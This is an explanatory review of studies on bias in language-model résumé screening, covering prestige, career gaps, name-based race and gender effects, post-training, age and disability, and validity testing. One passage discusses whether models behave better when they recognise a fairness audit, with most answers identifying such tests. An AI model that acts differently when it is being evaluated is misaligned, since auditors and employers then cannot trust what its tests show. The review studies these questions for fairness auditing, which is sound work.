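If a model scores a graduate of MIT above a graduate of a little-known university in Ecuador, it could be responding to the university or to the country. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, separated the two by adding a prestigious university in Mexico, UNAM, and a little-known one in the United States, Framingham State. Four small or older models scored otherwise identical candidates out of 10, and these are the average scores:

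| | United States | Latin America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prestigious | MIT, 7.76 | UNAM, 7.53 |
| Little known | Framingham State, 7.47 | Guayaquil, 7.45 |

The effect of prestige is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, about 0.19 points. The effect of country is the average of the left column minus the average of the right, about 0.13 points. These averages cover scholarships, loans, research grants and public policy as well as hiring. In the hiring cases alone, which concerned research scientists, the effect of prestige was 0.16 points and the effect of country was 0.19. A model that responds to a university's country could disadvantage many immigrants even if it ignores their names, because where people studied is a strong clue to where they come from.

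In another experiment, the candidate had published either in *Nature* or in a minor journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. Publishing in *Nature* raised the score by 1.94 points, while a degree from MIT rather than Guayaquil raised it by 0.34. The *Nature* paper helped the Guayaquil graduate more, by 2.13 points compared with 1.75 for the MIT graduate, perhaps because the MIT graduate was already close to the highest scores the models usually gave. The journal's effect reflects more than prestige, since a paper in *Nature* has passed a much more selective review.

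### Who benefits from a credential

A credential may not help everyone equally. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with human employers, a better résumé helped white-named applicants more than Black-named ones. *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, presented in August 2026, reports a similar pattern for gender in China. The researchers varied candidates' gender, grades and university, and had several language models select and rank them for 385,395 real job advertisements. High grades helped women less than men (by 0.113 in the regression), and so did an elite degree (by 0.066). The difference for grades grew when the prompt simulated time pressure.

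High-achieving women had 35% lower odds of selection than high-achieving men. If the regression coefficients are in log odds, the weaker reward for women's grades would lower their odds by only about 11%. Most of the gap would then come from something else, such as a penalty for women regardless of grades.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their American résumés. A one-standard-deviation increase in general skills had a weight of 0.19 for white men without a disability and 0.32 for otherwise similar women. The rewards were also larger for Black and disabled candidates. The studies tested different models, countries and credentials, so it is unclear why their results conflict.

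### Has post-training overlooked prestige?

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an author's university affected GPT-4o-mini's quality scores for scientific papers more than the author's gender or race did. The model reviewed ten published papers many times, with only the supposed author's name and university changed. When the university was less prestigious, such as Bridgewater State instead of Harvard, the model scored papers about 1% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. The overall effects of gender and race on quality scores were no more than 0.3%.

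Howell and colleagues argue that developers have used post-training to correct how models treat demographic groups, but have made no comparable effort on institutional status. This is plausible, but they tested only one post-trained model, so they could not tell what post-training had changed. Wang and colleagues also found that post-training enlarged demographic effects that had been small, which fits poorly with the argument. A near-zero effect of names in another model could therefore mean that post-training removed a bias, that two biases cancel out, or that there was little bias to begin with.

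Post-training increased the weight that models gave to the qualifications Wang and colleagues measured. It might also have increased the weight of prestige, which they did not vary. Varying the candidate's university in tests of the same pairs of base and post-trained models would show whether it did.

### Why the education effects differ

Gemini's penalty of 0.06 points for a bachelor's degree seems to conflict with claims that prestige strongly influences models. But Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache included Gemini 2.0 Flash among the four models they tested, and in their study the more prestigious universities gained 0.21 points across all types of case. A difference between models therefore can't be the main explanation for the conflict.

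Hoffmann and colleagues compared levels of degree, while Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache compared universities. The Malt profiles in the first experiment also contained more direct evidence, such as completed projects and client ratings, so a degree may have added less information. The scientists in the second experiment were applying for research jobs, where a university's reputation may seem more relevant.

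The results also differ less than they appear to, since even 0.21 points is less than a tenth of Gemini's penalty for too little experience. On current evidence, prestige has a modest influence, which matters most near a strict cutoff or when a model ranks similar candidates against one another.

### Career gaps

When asked directly, language models tend to judge candidates with employment gaps favourably. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models whether they agreed that candidates with a gap do as well on the job as those without one. It also asked whether they agreed that such candidates do worse, to check that a model wasn't simply agreeing with whatever it read. It combined the answers to both claims, across 12 languages, into a score from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour candidates with gaps. Every model scored above zero, from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78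 for GPT-5.2. Some models were less favourable than their combined scores suggest. Qwen3-235B, for example, firmly rejected the claim that people with gaps do worse, but on average it also slightly disagreed that they do as well. Guey and colleagues know of no published study that has established which claim is true.

But models that give this answer might still mark down a résumé with a gap. *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening* (Moone, 2026) describes an experiment by business students at the University of Illinois. They wrote résumés for 20 job descriptions, made versions with an unexplained gap of one or two years, and had a language model score them. The gaps lowered the scores significantly, as did stuffing a résumé with keywords from the job description. More prestigious universities or employers made no significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule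 out an effect of the size found elsewhere.

This doesn't prove that the model's choices contradicted the answers models give about gaps. The students did not set out to test the same models as Guey and colleagues, and a gap may shorten a person's total experience. Under Wang and colleagues' weights, losing two years of experience would cut a candidate's odds by about 65%, even if the model did not penalize the gap itself. A cleaner test would give both candidates the same total experience and most recent job, and change only the dates.

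The reason for a gap may also matter. NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023) reports an early experiment in which models decided whether a résumé belonged to a job category such as teaching or construction. Mentioning a break for parental duties changed some of the answers from Claude and GPT-3.5, but not from Google's Bard. These models are long out of date, and sorting résumés by occupation differs from choosing whom to interview. Still, the break was irrelevant to the job category, so it should not have changed any answers.

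For *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi‐Automated Hiring Systems* (2025), Njoto, Cheong and colleagues sent CVs to 211 real job advertisements in the US. Parents who had taken a long leave to care for children received fewer responses than people with uninterrupted careers, and the penalty was largest for fathers. Because both software and people influenced the responses, the experiment can't show how much of the penalty came from a model.

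Penalising career gaps would hurt women more often than men, even if a model treated mothers and fathers alike. Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* notes that women's CVs are more likely to show parental leave. A gap can therefore act as a proxy for gender.

Some systems avoid penalizing career gaps by leaving out dates. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a matching tool that compares skills and experience without considering when someone acquired them or whether they worked continuously. It also leaves out employer and university names, so it can't reward their prestige. Recruiters and clients still see the full CV later and may apply their own preferences.

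### Unusual careers

People who change careers usually have experience unrelated to the new job, and some are overqualified for it. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined how the sentences in a model's written reasoning affected its decision on whether to interview candidates for an IT job. It estimated each sentence's effect by regenerating parts of the reasoning, because a sentence near the end may only restate a decision that earlier sentences settled. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified were among those that pushed the model most strongly against an interview. Mentioning something unrelated to the job also made an interview less likely, even if it was harmless, such as the candidate speaking both English and Spanish.

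Gemini, by contrast, slightly rewarded developers with nine years of experience when the brief asked for five. The two results are compatible if models penalize candidates for having held a more senior post rather than for having worked longer. The results could also differ because they come from different models and jobs.

### Is it a mistake to reward a credential?

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why an employer might sensibly consider a degree even if it taught nothing useful. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. Completing a course of length *L* requires *L*/2 in effort from the able worker and *L* from the less able worker. Employers pay 2 to people who have completed the course and 1 to everyone else.

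The course therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. An able worker will take it if *L*/2 is less than 1, and a less able worker will take it if *L* is less than 1. If *L* is 1.5, the course costs able workers 0.75 and would cost the others 1.5, so only the able workers take it and the employers' assumption turns out to be right. In Spence's terms, the degree is a signal, and it works because it costs able people less.

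The more the cost of a credential depends on family background, the less employers can learn from it about ability. Suppose an able worker would also have to give up earnings worth 0.4 that their family relies on. The course now costs them 1.15, so they don't take it, and employers pay them 1. Suppose a less able worker's parents pay for tutoring that halves the effort. The course now costs that worker 0.75, so they take it, and employers pay them 2.

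Prestige does seem to carry some information about performance. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (2026) found that judges from elite law schools were more productive early on and more influential, as measured by citations. But higher courts reversed their decisions as often as those of other judges.

Attending an elite law school was associated with promotion throughout judges' careers, while clerking for an elite court helped them win promotion mainly in their first years on the bench. If the law school were only a substitute for better evidence, one would expect its influence to fade by the time a judge had twenty years of decisions to evaluate.

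A common objection is that rewarding prestige counts the same advantage twice. Someone who attended a famous university may find it easier to get a first job at a famous company, so a model that gives points for both may be rewarding one early opportunity twice.

Whether this objection is right about accuracy depends on where the weights come from. If a developer fits them to good data on job performance, the regression divides the credit between the university and the company according to what each adds. A general language model gets its weights from web text and post-training, and nothing in that process ensures that it counts overlapping credentials properly. The objection can hold on grounds of fairness even when the prediction is accurate. An employer may reasonably choose either to accept the more accurate prediction or to avoid extending an advantage that began with someone's family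 income.

Experiments that change only the university can't show whether the prediction is accurate. Howell and colleagues gave the model the whole paper, so the author's university added no information about what the paper contained, and they have a good case for calling the lower quality scores a bias. But a résumé describes a person only partially. Two people whose résumés differ only in the university could also differ in ability, and the university might be a clue to that difference. To show that a model gives the university too much weight, researchers would need to know how well people with otherwise similar résumés went on to perform. Employers have that information only for the people they hired.

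The models tested on Chinese job advertisements gave women less credit than men for an elite degree, which is harder to defend than rewarding the degree equally. If the degree is evidence of ability, one would expect it to be evidence of a woman's ability too. To justify the difference, an employer would need to show that the degree predicts performance less well for women, not just that good universities produce good employees.

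## How names signalling race and gender change model decisions

A name is not evidence of ability, so a model whose decision changes when only the name changes is treating equally qualified people differently. Researchers have tested dozens of language models this way. The best-known early tests found that models favoured White-sounding names, while most recent ones find small advantages for Black-sounding and women's names, or no clear difference. But tests of the same model have also disagreed, so the age of the model explains less of the change in results than it appears to.

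### The tests of 2024

In March 2024, three Bloomberg journalists gave equally qualified résumés names typical of different groups. They had GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's most widely used model, rank the résumés 1,000 times for a financial analyst job. According to The Business of Fashion, Black Americans' names were the least likely to come first, while Asian women and white men generally did better. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes the journalists' conclusion that the differences would fail benchmarks for adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one group that US employment law treats as possible evidence of discrimination. The preferences also depended on the job. ZDNET reported that for a human resources role, GPT-3.5 was nearly twice as likely to rank a Hispanic woman first as a man from any of the groups.

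Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, disputed that Bloomberg's results were statistically significant. One result, cited by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, does look weak. GPT-3.5 ranked Black women first for a software engineering job in 11% of tests. If each ranking contained eight candidates, each candidate would come first 12.5% of the time by chance. Over 1,000 rankings, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

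Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, all built on the open model Mistral 7B. They took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put different first names on each résumé, always with the surname Williams. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés whose embeddings were closest to it. This gave 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names were significantly over-represented among the selected résumés in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

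The often-quoted 85.1% is the share of tests in which White names had a statistically significant advantage, however small, not the share of places that went to White applicants.

The result also depended on how common the names were. The researchers had chosen White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in only 22.2%. So the models may have been responding to how familiar the names were more than to race. Such a preference could still harm applicants with rare names, but it makes the 85.1% result poor evidence that the models had learned a racial preference.

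### Fourteen models in one test

The clearest evidence of a reversal comes from Gao and colleagues, who gave 14 general language models the same yes-or-no test. The researchers took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, from companies like those in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, and created four pairs of profiles for each posting. The profiles in each of the 24,024 pairs differed only in name. Each model judged every profile separately.

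In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women. Gaps are in percentage points. A dagger marks gaps that remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Model, oldest first | Answered "yes" | Race gap | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12† | +1.92† |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80† |
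| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61† | −1.85† |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01† | −0.84† |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53† |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68† |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04† | −2.12† |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70† | −0.41† |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04† | −0.63† |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
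| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67† | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60† | −0.67† |

(The "yes" rates come from the race test. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 and the only one with a significant gap in favour of White names or men. It gave both profiles the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs, advanced only the White-named profile in 953, and advanced only the Black-named profile in 443. The callback gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

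McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this difference. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 698 would favour the White name. The standard deviation for that many tosses is √1,396 / 2, or about 18.7. The actual 953 is 255 more than expected, which is 13.7 standard deviations. Squaring this gives the test statistic, which can be calculated directly from the two counts, *b* = 953 and *c* = 443:

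χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 510² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation for a value of 186. (Gao and colleagues apply a small correction, which gives 185.6.) The test treats the pairs as independent, but each posting supplied four of them, so the researchers also resampled whole postings and found a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

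The 2.12-point gap is small compared with the 91% of profiles that GPT-3.5-turbo advanced, but it means the model rejected Black-named profiles about a quarter more often than White-named ones. Few employers would use a screener that advances nine applicants out of ten, and the test can't show how large the gap would be if the model had to be as selective as they are.

Names can affect a model's decisions even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-oss-120b advanced only the White-named profile in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named one in 1,421, which gives a test statistic of about 0.5. But changing the name changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs, twice the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo. The model advanced only 13% of profiles, so for nearly half of those it advanced, it rejected the same profile with the other name.

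Some of this is probably general instability. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiment, changing punctuation or a synonym altered about 5% of decisions. Running the same test with two White names in each pair would show how much of the rest is related to race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used another kind of control, a résumé with no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate lower scores with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, a shared penalty that comparing racial groups alone would not reveal.

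Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest that post-training caused both. In their figures, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.31, but it drops to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so there is no sign of a common cause among the newer models.

The comparison between generations also depends on that one model. Many of the later models are small or inexpensive versions, such as Haiku, Flash and mini, and the researchers switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. Other studies can help show whether models from 2023 generally favoured White men.

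### Other tests of GPT-3.5

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed the names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, then had models rate each application from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly higher than White ones. The other models they tested, including Claude 2 and Claude Instant, also from 2023, generally did the same. Gaebler and colleagues estimate that these differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cutoffs.

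An, Huang, Lin and Tai found a third pattern, which they describe in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and had five models score them from 0 to 100. These are GPT-3.5's average scores compared with White men:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-sounding name | 0 | +0.223 |
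| Black-sounding name | −0.303 | +0.379 |

One of the five models scored men 0.303 points lower when they had a Black-sounding name rather than a White-sounding one, but scored women 0.156 points higher. Averaged over men and women, the effect is about −0.07, so auditors who looked at race alone could easily miss the penalty for Black men. All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

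These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they can affect who advances. An and colleagues estimate that if an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, or about 35% of applicants, Black men's chances of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage points, while white women's would rise by 1.4 points and Black women's by 1.7.

The four tests of GPT-3.5 therefore disagree about who benefits:

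| Test | Task | Race | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg | Rank résumés | Black names least often first for a financial analyst job | Varied with the job |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate teachers from 1 to 5 | Minority names slightly higher | Women slightly higher |
| An and colleagues | Score résumés from 0 to 100 | Black men lower, Black women higher | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer "yes" or "no" | White names favoured | Men favoured |

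OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times under the same name, so some of these researchers may have tested different versions, but that can't fully explain their differing results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of résumé screening that used the same version, from June 2023. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, though it did find discrimination over pregnancy and political affiliation.

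The reversal that Gao and colleagues found holds in their own test, but the other results do not support the broader claim that models from 2023 favoured White men and later models did not.

### Choosing between a man and a woman

The evidence on gender is more consistent. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs for 700 job descriptions in 70 professions. One CV carried a man's name and the other a woman's, and each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Giving a CV a woman's name instead of a man's raised its chance of selection by nearly 14 percentage points. Every model favoured women overall. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels, assigned equally to the men's and women's CVs, the difference disappeared.

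When the same models rated each CV separately, they scored women only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men. If the scores followed a bell curve, that difference would put the woman ahead in about 53% of pairs. The models chose women more often than that when comparing two candidates directly, so the comparison seems to have strengthened the preference, although many tied scores could also hide a small difference.

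The models Rozado tested favoured women most in professions where women are already common. The Bocconi experiments found the same pattern across occupations, but the average gap between men and women was near zero, and women were at a disadvantage in jobs dominated by men. Rozado found an advantage for women in those jobs too, except in carpentry, where the difference was not statistically significant.

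Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in Japanese for *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, because a preference for women could reflect American or European ideas about diversity. They converted 60 résumés from an earlier dataset to the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 men's and 12 women's names. On a ten-point scale, five models scored women an average of 0.162 points higher than men. They also rated women higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan.

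Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear difference, and GPT-4o showed the largest difference relative to the variation in its scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured women here but showed no gender gap in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test. The résumés described American careers and had been rewritten in Japanese by Claude, so they are only a partial test of how models treat Japanese applicants.

The original dataset came from Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*. They found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. For eight of the ten, changing the résumé's content did not change the bias.

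### Newer and larger models

The most recent hiring audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), covers models closer to the frontier. It tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight ones (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). The researchers put 40 names, representing men and women from four racial groups, on each of 12 résumés. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist it, and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers also ran the tests on loan applications and emergency medical cases.

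One study found no clear difference in any of its 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons. The models shortlisted 56% of job applications, and the callback gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Applications with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. That difference would have been significant if it were the only comparison, but it was not significant after the correction.

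Their estimate of the shortlisting gap is precise enough to rule out an average gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points. But it comes from only 12 résumés, and one of the five models could still have a gap that the average doesn't show. Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test, showed no clear difference here in ratings or rankings.

Models might behave better when they recognise an audit. When the researchers showed models one résumé under four names and later asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, but none did when the models had seen a single application. Recognition is therefore a less likely explanation for the small gaps in ratings and shortlisting. It remains possible, though, because models identified the request as "a test of fairness" much more often when the question offered that as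 an option.

### Why the results changed

The usual explanation is that developers used post-training to remove bias against women and minorities and went too far. Gaebler and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their study, but did not test it. One way to test it is to compare models before and after post-training. Wang and colleagues did this with résumés that stated each candidate's race and gender, and found that post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large.

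Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, used names to signal candidates' race and gender to ten pairs of base and post-trained models. The models chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. On average, post-training shifted their choices towards Black and female candidates by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, however, the average racial shift was close to zero. The base version of Gemma 3 chose Black candidates 7.1 points less often than White ones, and post-training reduced this gap to 0.2 points. The base version of Granite 4 chose Black candidates 6.5 points less often, while the post-trained version chose them 1.0 point more often.

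Post-training therefore corrected Gemma's bias without overcorrecting. The average shift towards women depended heavily on one model, Nemotron Nano 3, but a smaller shift remained without it. These results may differ from Wang and colleagues' because the two studies signalled candidates' race and gender differently. Post-training might teach a model to respond more to the word "Black" than to a name associated with Black people. The studies also used different sets of models.

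Neither study can show what changed after 2023, because Bone and colleagues used only models released in 2025 or later. An easy check would be to run Gao and colleagues' test on open models from 2023 that exist in both base and post-trained versions, such as Llama 2. If both versions favoured White names, weaker post-training in 2023 would be a good explanation for the reversal.

There is less evidence that model size explains these differences. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B had almost none. But the two models come from different releases, and Qwen3.5-397B, which is larger than either, had a clear gap. Rozado found no consistent relationship between size and gender bias. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to compare models of several sizes from the same release.

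Reasoning may reduce bias more in some models than in others. The reasoning models Rozado tested were no less biased than the others. But when Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. They describe that experiment as exploratory, and it covered only hiring.

The difference between embedding models and chatbots might explain why Wilson and Caliskan's results differ so much from the later ones. Their models started from a version of Mistral that had not been trained to answer questions, so they may lack whatever changes post-training makes to how chatbots treat names. One of the three, GritLM, can both produce embeddings and write answers, so researchers could test this directly by ranking the same résumés by their embeddings and then having the model score them in words. None of these studies made that comparison,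 and the reversal with equally common names is a competing explanation.

In an experiment on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests separately but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran later looked for the same reversal in hiring and did not find it. However, they allowed ties, whereas Rozado made models choose one candidate. A forced choice turns even a slight preference into a decision, so it may produce larger gaps between groups.

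The favoured group can also differ between outputs within a single study. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Nghiem and colleagues used more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries and found that the models favoured White women's names. But Vohra and Ravikiran note that the models favoured some groups when comparing candidates and penalised the same groups when setting pay.

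Changes to the prompt do not seem to explain why Gaebler and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 differ from Gao and colleagues'. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions in four ways, removed the interview transcripts, and told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The model still tended to favour women and minorities. But their prompts were all quite similar, and adding details about the employer can produce gaps that do not appear with a short prompt.

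On this evidence, post-training probably contributes to the preference for women and, in some models, reduces or reverses a racial bias. Post-training can't explain why two tests of the same version of GPT-3.5 disagreed. The results more likely differed because researchers used different candidates and jobs and asked for different kinds of answers.

### Age and disability

Post-training helped some groups but hurt older candidates. Bone and colleagues also varied candidates' graduation dates to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. Post-training made models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose the older candidates, with a drop in eight of the ten models. Granite 4 had no age gap before post-training and a 10-point gap afterwards. Among the post-trained models, the penalty for older candidates ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points.

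The researchers examined intermediate versions of Olmo 3 to see when the penalty appeared. It increased during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. This stage also did the most to improve the model's ability to choose candidates whose skills and background matched the job.

Part of the age penalty may come from the experiment's design, which changed the graduation date but left the rest of the profile alone. Older candidates therefore had no more experience to show for the extra decades. A model might mark them down for slow progress without having learned a general preference for youth. Real applicants over 45 usually have longer work histories, which the models in other experiments rewarded heavily. ChatGPT also gave older men higher ratings, so the penalty may not apply to every model.

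Disability rarely shows in a name, so researchers have to mention it elsewhere in the résumé. Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT ranked résumés with a disability-related award first only 25% of the time. An audit of race and gender alone would also have missed the disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found. None of these audits tested caste, although some Indian surnames reveal it.

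## How to test a model for inherited hiring norms

A name-swap test shows whether a model's decisions change when only the applicant's name changes, but not whether those decisions are good. A screener that accepted résumés at random would pass because it would favour no group on average, and one that rejected everybody would pass because it would have no callback gap.

Names are also only one clue to an applicant's background. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney. Versions of the same résumé listed the same language and differed only in a passage about community work and interests, which in most of them hinted at one of five backgrounds, such as Vietnamese or First Nations. Nine open models identified the intended background about 76% of the time. They always identified it when the clues were explicit, but with faint clues the rate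 ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. Yet background made little difference when the models scored the résumés for a job. Minority candidates' scores differed from those of their Anglo counterparts by less than 0.13 points out of 100 on average.

A short, artificial prompt can hide a gap too. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added realistic details to the prompt, such as information about the company's culture or an instruction to be selective. Race and gender gaps of up to 12% then appeared in models that had looked fair in simpler tests. An employer should therefore run a name-swap test with the prompt it actually uses. But swapping names can't reveal a norm that has little to do with race or gender, such as a preference for famous employers.

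### Can the model recognise a better candidate?

To measure how well a screener judges candidates, researchers need to know already which candidates are better. They can't learn this from past hiring decisions, because recruiters make mistakes and nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead construct pairs of résumés in which one candidate is better by design, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*.

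They divide everything on a résumé into attributes that are relevant to the job and attributes that are not. If *R*(*a*) is the set of candidate *a*'s relevant attributes, a valid screener has to satisfy two axioms:

- **Strict preference:** if *R*(*a*) contains everything in *R*(*b*) and something more, the screener prefers *a*.
- **Indifference:** if *R*(*a*) = *R*(*b*), the screener treats *a* and *b* as equal.

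Neither axiom applies when each candidate has something the other lacks, such as when one has five more years of experience and the other has a master's degree. This makes the axioms hard to dispute, but it also means they don't cover the trade-offs where hiring norms matter most. A model could satisfy both axioms and still give far too much weight to degrees.

The researchers started with 186 job descriptions, mostly from technology companies. For each one, a language model listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. It then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added preferred ones to make a stronger candidate. To make equally qualified pairs, it reworded the base résumé without changing the qualifications, and the researchers added names or awards that signalled race and gender.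 Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote some of the résumés, in case models favoured their own writing. An auditor can repeat the procedure with new job descriptions so that the models being tested can't have memorised the answers.

Nine models then compared the two résumés in each pair and answered "first", "second" or "abstain". Castleman and colleagues calculated two scores from the answers:

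criterion validity = (1 / |*S*|) Σ 1[*P*(*c*⁺, *c*⁻) = *c*⁺]

discriminant validity = (1 / |*E*|) Σ 1[*P*(*a*, *b*) = abstain]

*S* is the set of unequal pairs, *E* is the set of equal pairs and *P* is the model's answer. The indicator 1[…] is one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the stronger candidate, *c*⁺, and discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains. An auditor needs both scores, because a model that always abstained would have perfect discriminant validity and a criterion validity of zero.

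The table gives criterion validity for six of the models. The two figures in each cell are for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification differs | Three qualifications differ | Errors that were abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 94% |
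| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 93% |

Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were abstentions, so its score of 0.50 does not mean it chose at random. If that proportion also holds for the hardest pairs, it picked the weaker candidate in only about 3% of them. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher, but on the same assumption it picked the weaker candidate in more than a fifth of the hardest pairs. An employer that passes undecided cases to a person would be better off with GPT-4o-mini.

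Newer models have replaced all nine. The larger and newer of the nine generally did better, so current models would probably score higher, and the method is now more useful than the scores.

Some of the recorded errors may not be errors. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the candidate's "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models abstained. In another, for a job that asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", one candidate had a degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which seems reasonable if the second candidate had enough experience. *Can AI Judge You?*, which builds its résumés in much the same way, had 15 experts compare pairs that differed in one qualification. The experts agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 judgments. The pairs were different, so this figure isn't directly comparable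 with Claude's 0.87, but it suggests that a perfect score is too much to expect.

Castleman and colleagues also repeated the test with real résumés posted on Reddit, adding or removing qualifications as before. For software engineers, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average. Abstentions on unequal pairs rose by 0.10, so the drop came from models declining to choose more often, not from picking the wrong person more often. Llama 3.3 70B's validity fell the most, from 0.72 to 0.43, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's hardly changed.

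Pairs of equally qualified candidates also show whom a model favours when it should abstain. When only names signalled race and gender, models wrongly chose candidates from each group at similar rates, from 10% for White men to 12% for Black women. When the résumés mentioned an award or a role in a professional association, the rate was 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the other groups. The invented awards may explain part of this difference, since a prize from a "European Men's Professional Association" would look odd on a real résumé. When the models had to choose a candidate, they also selected White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

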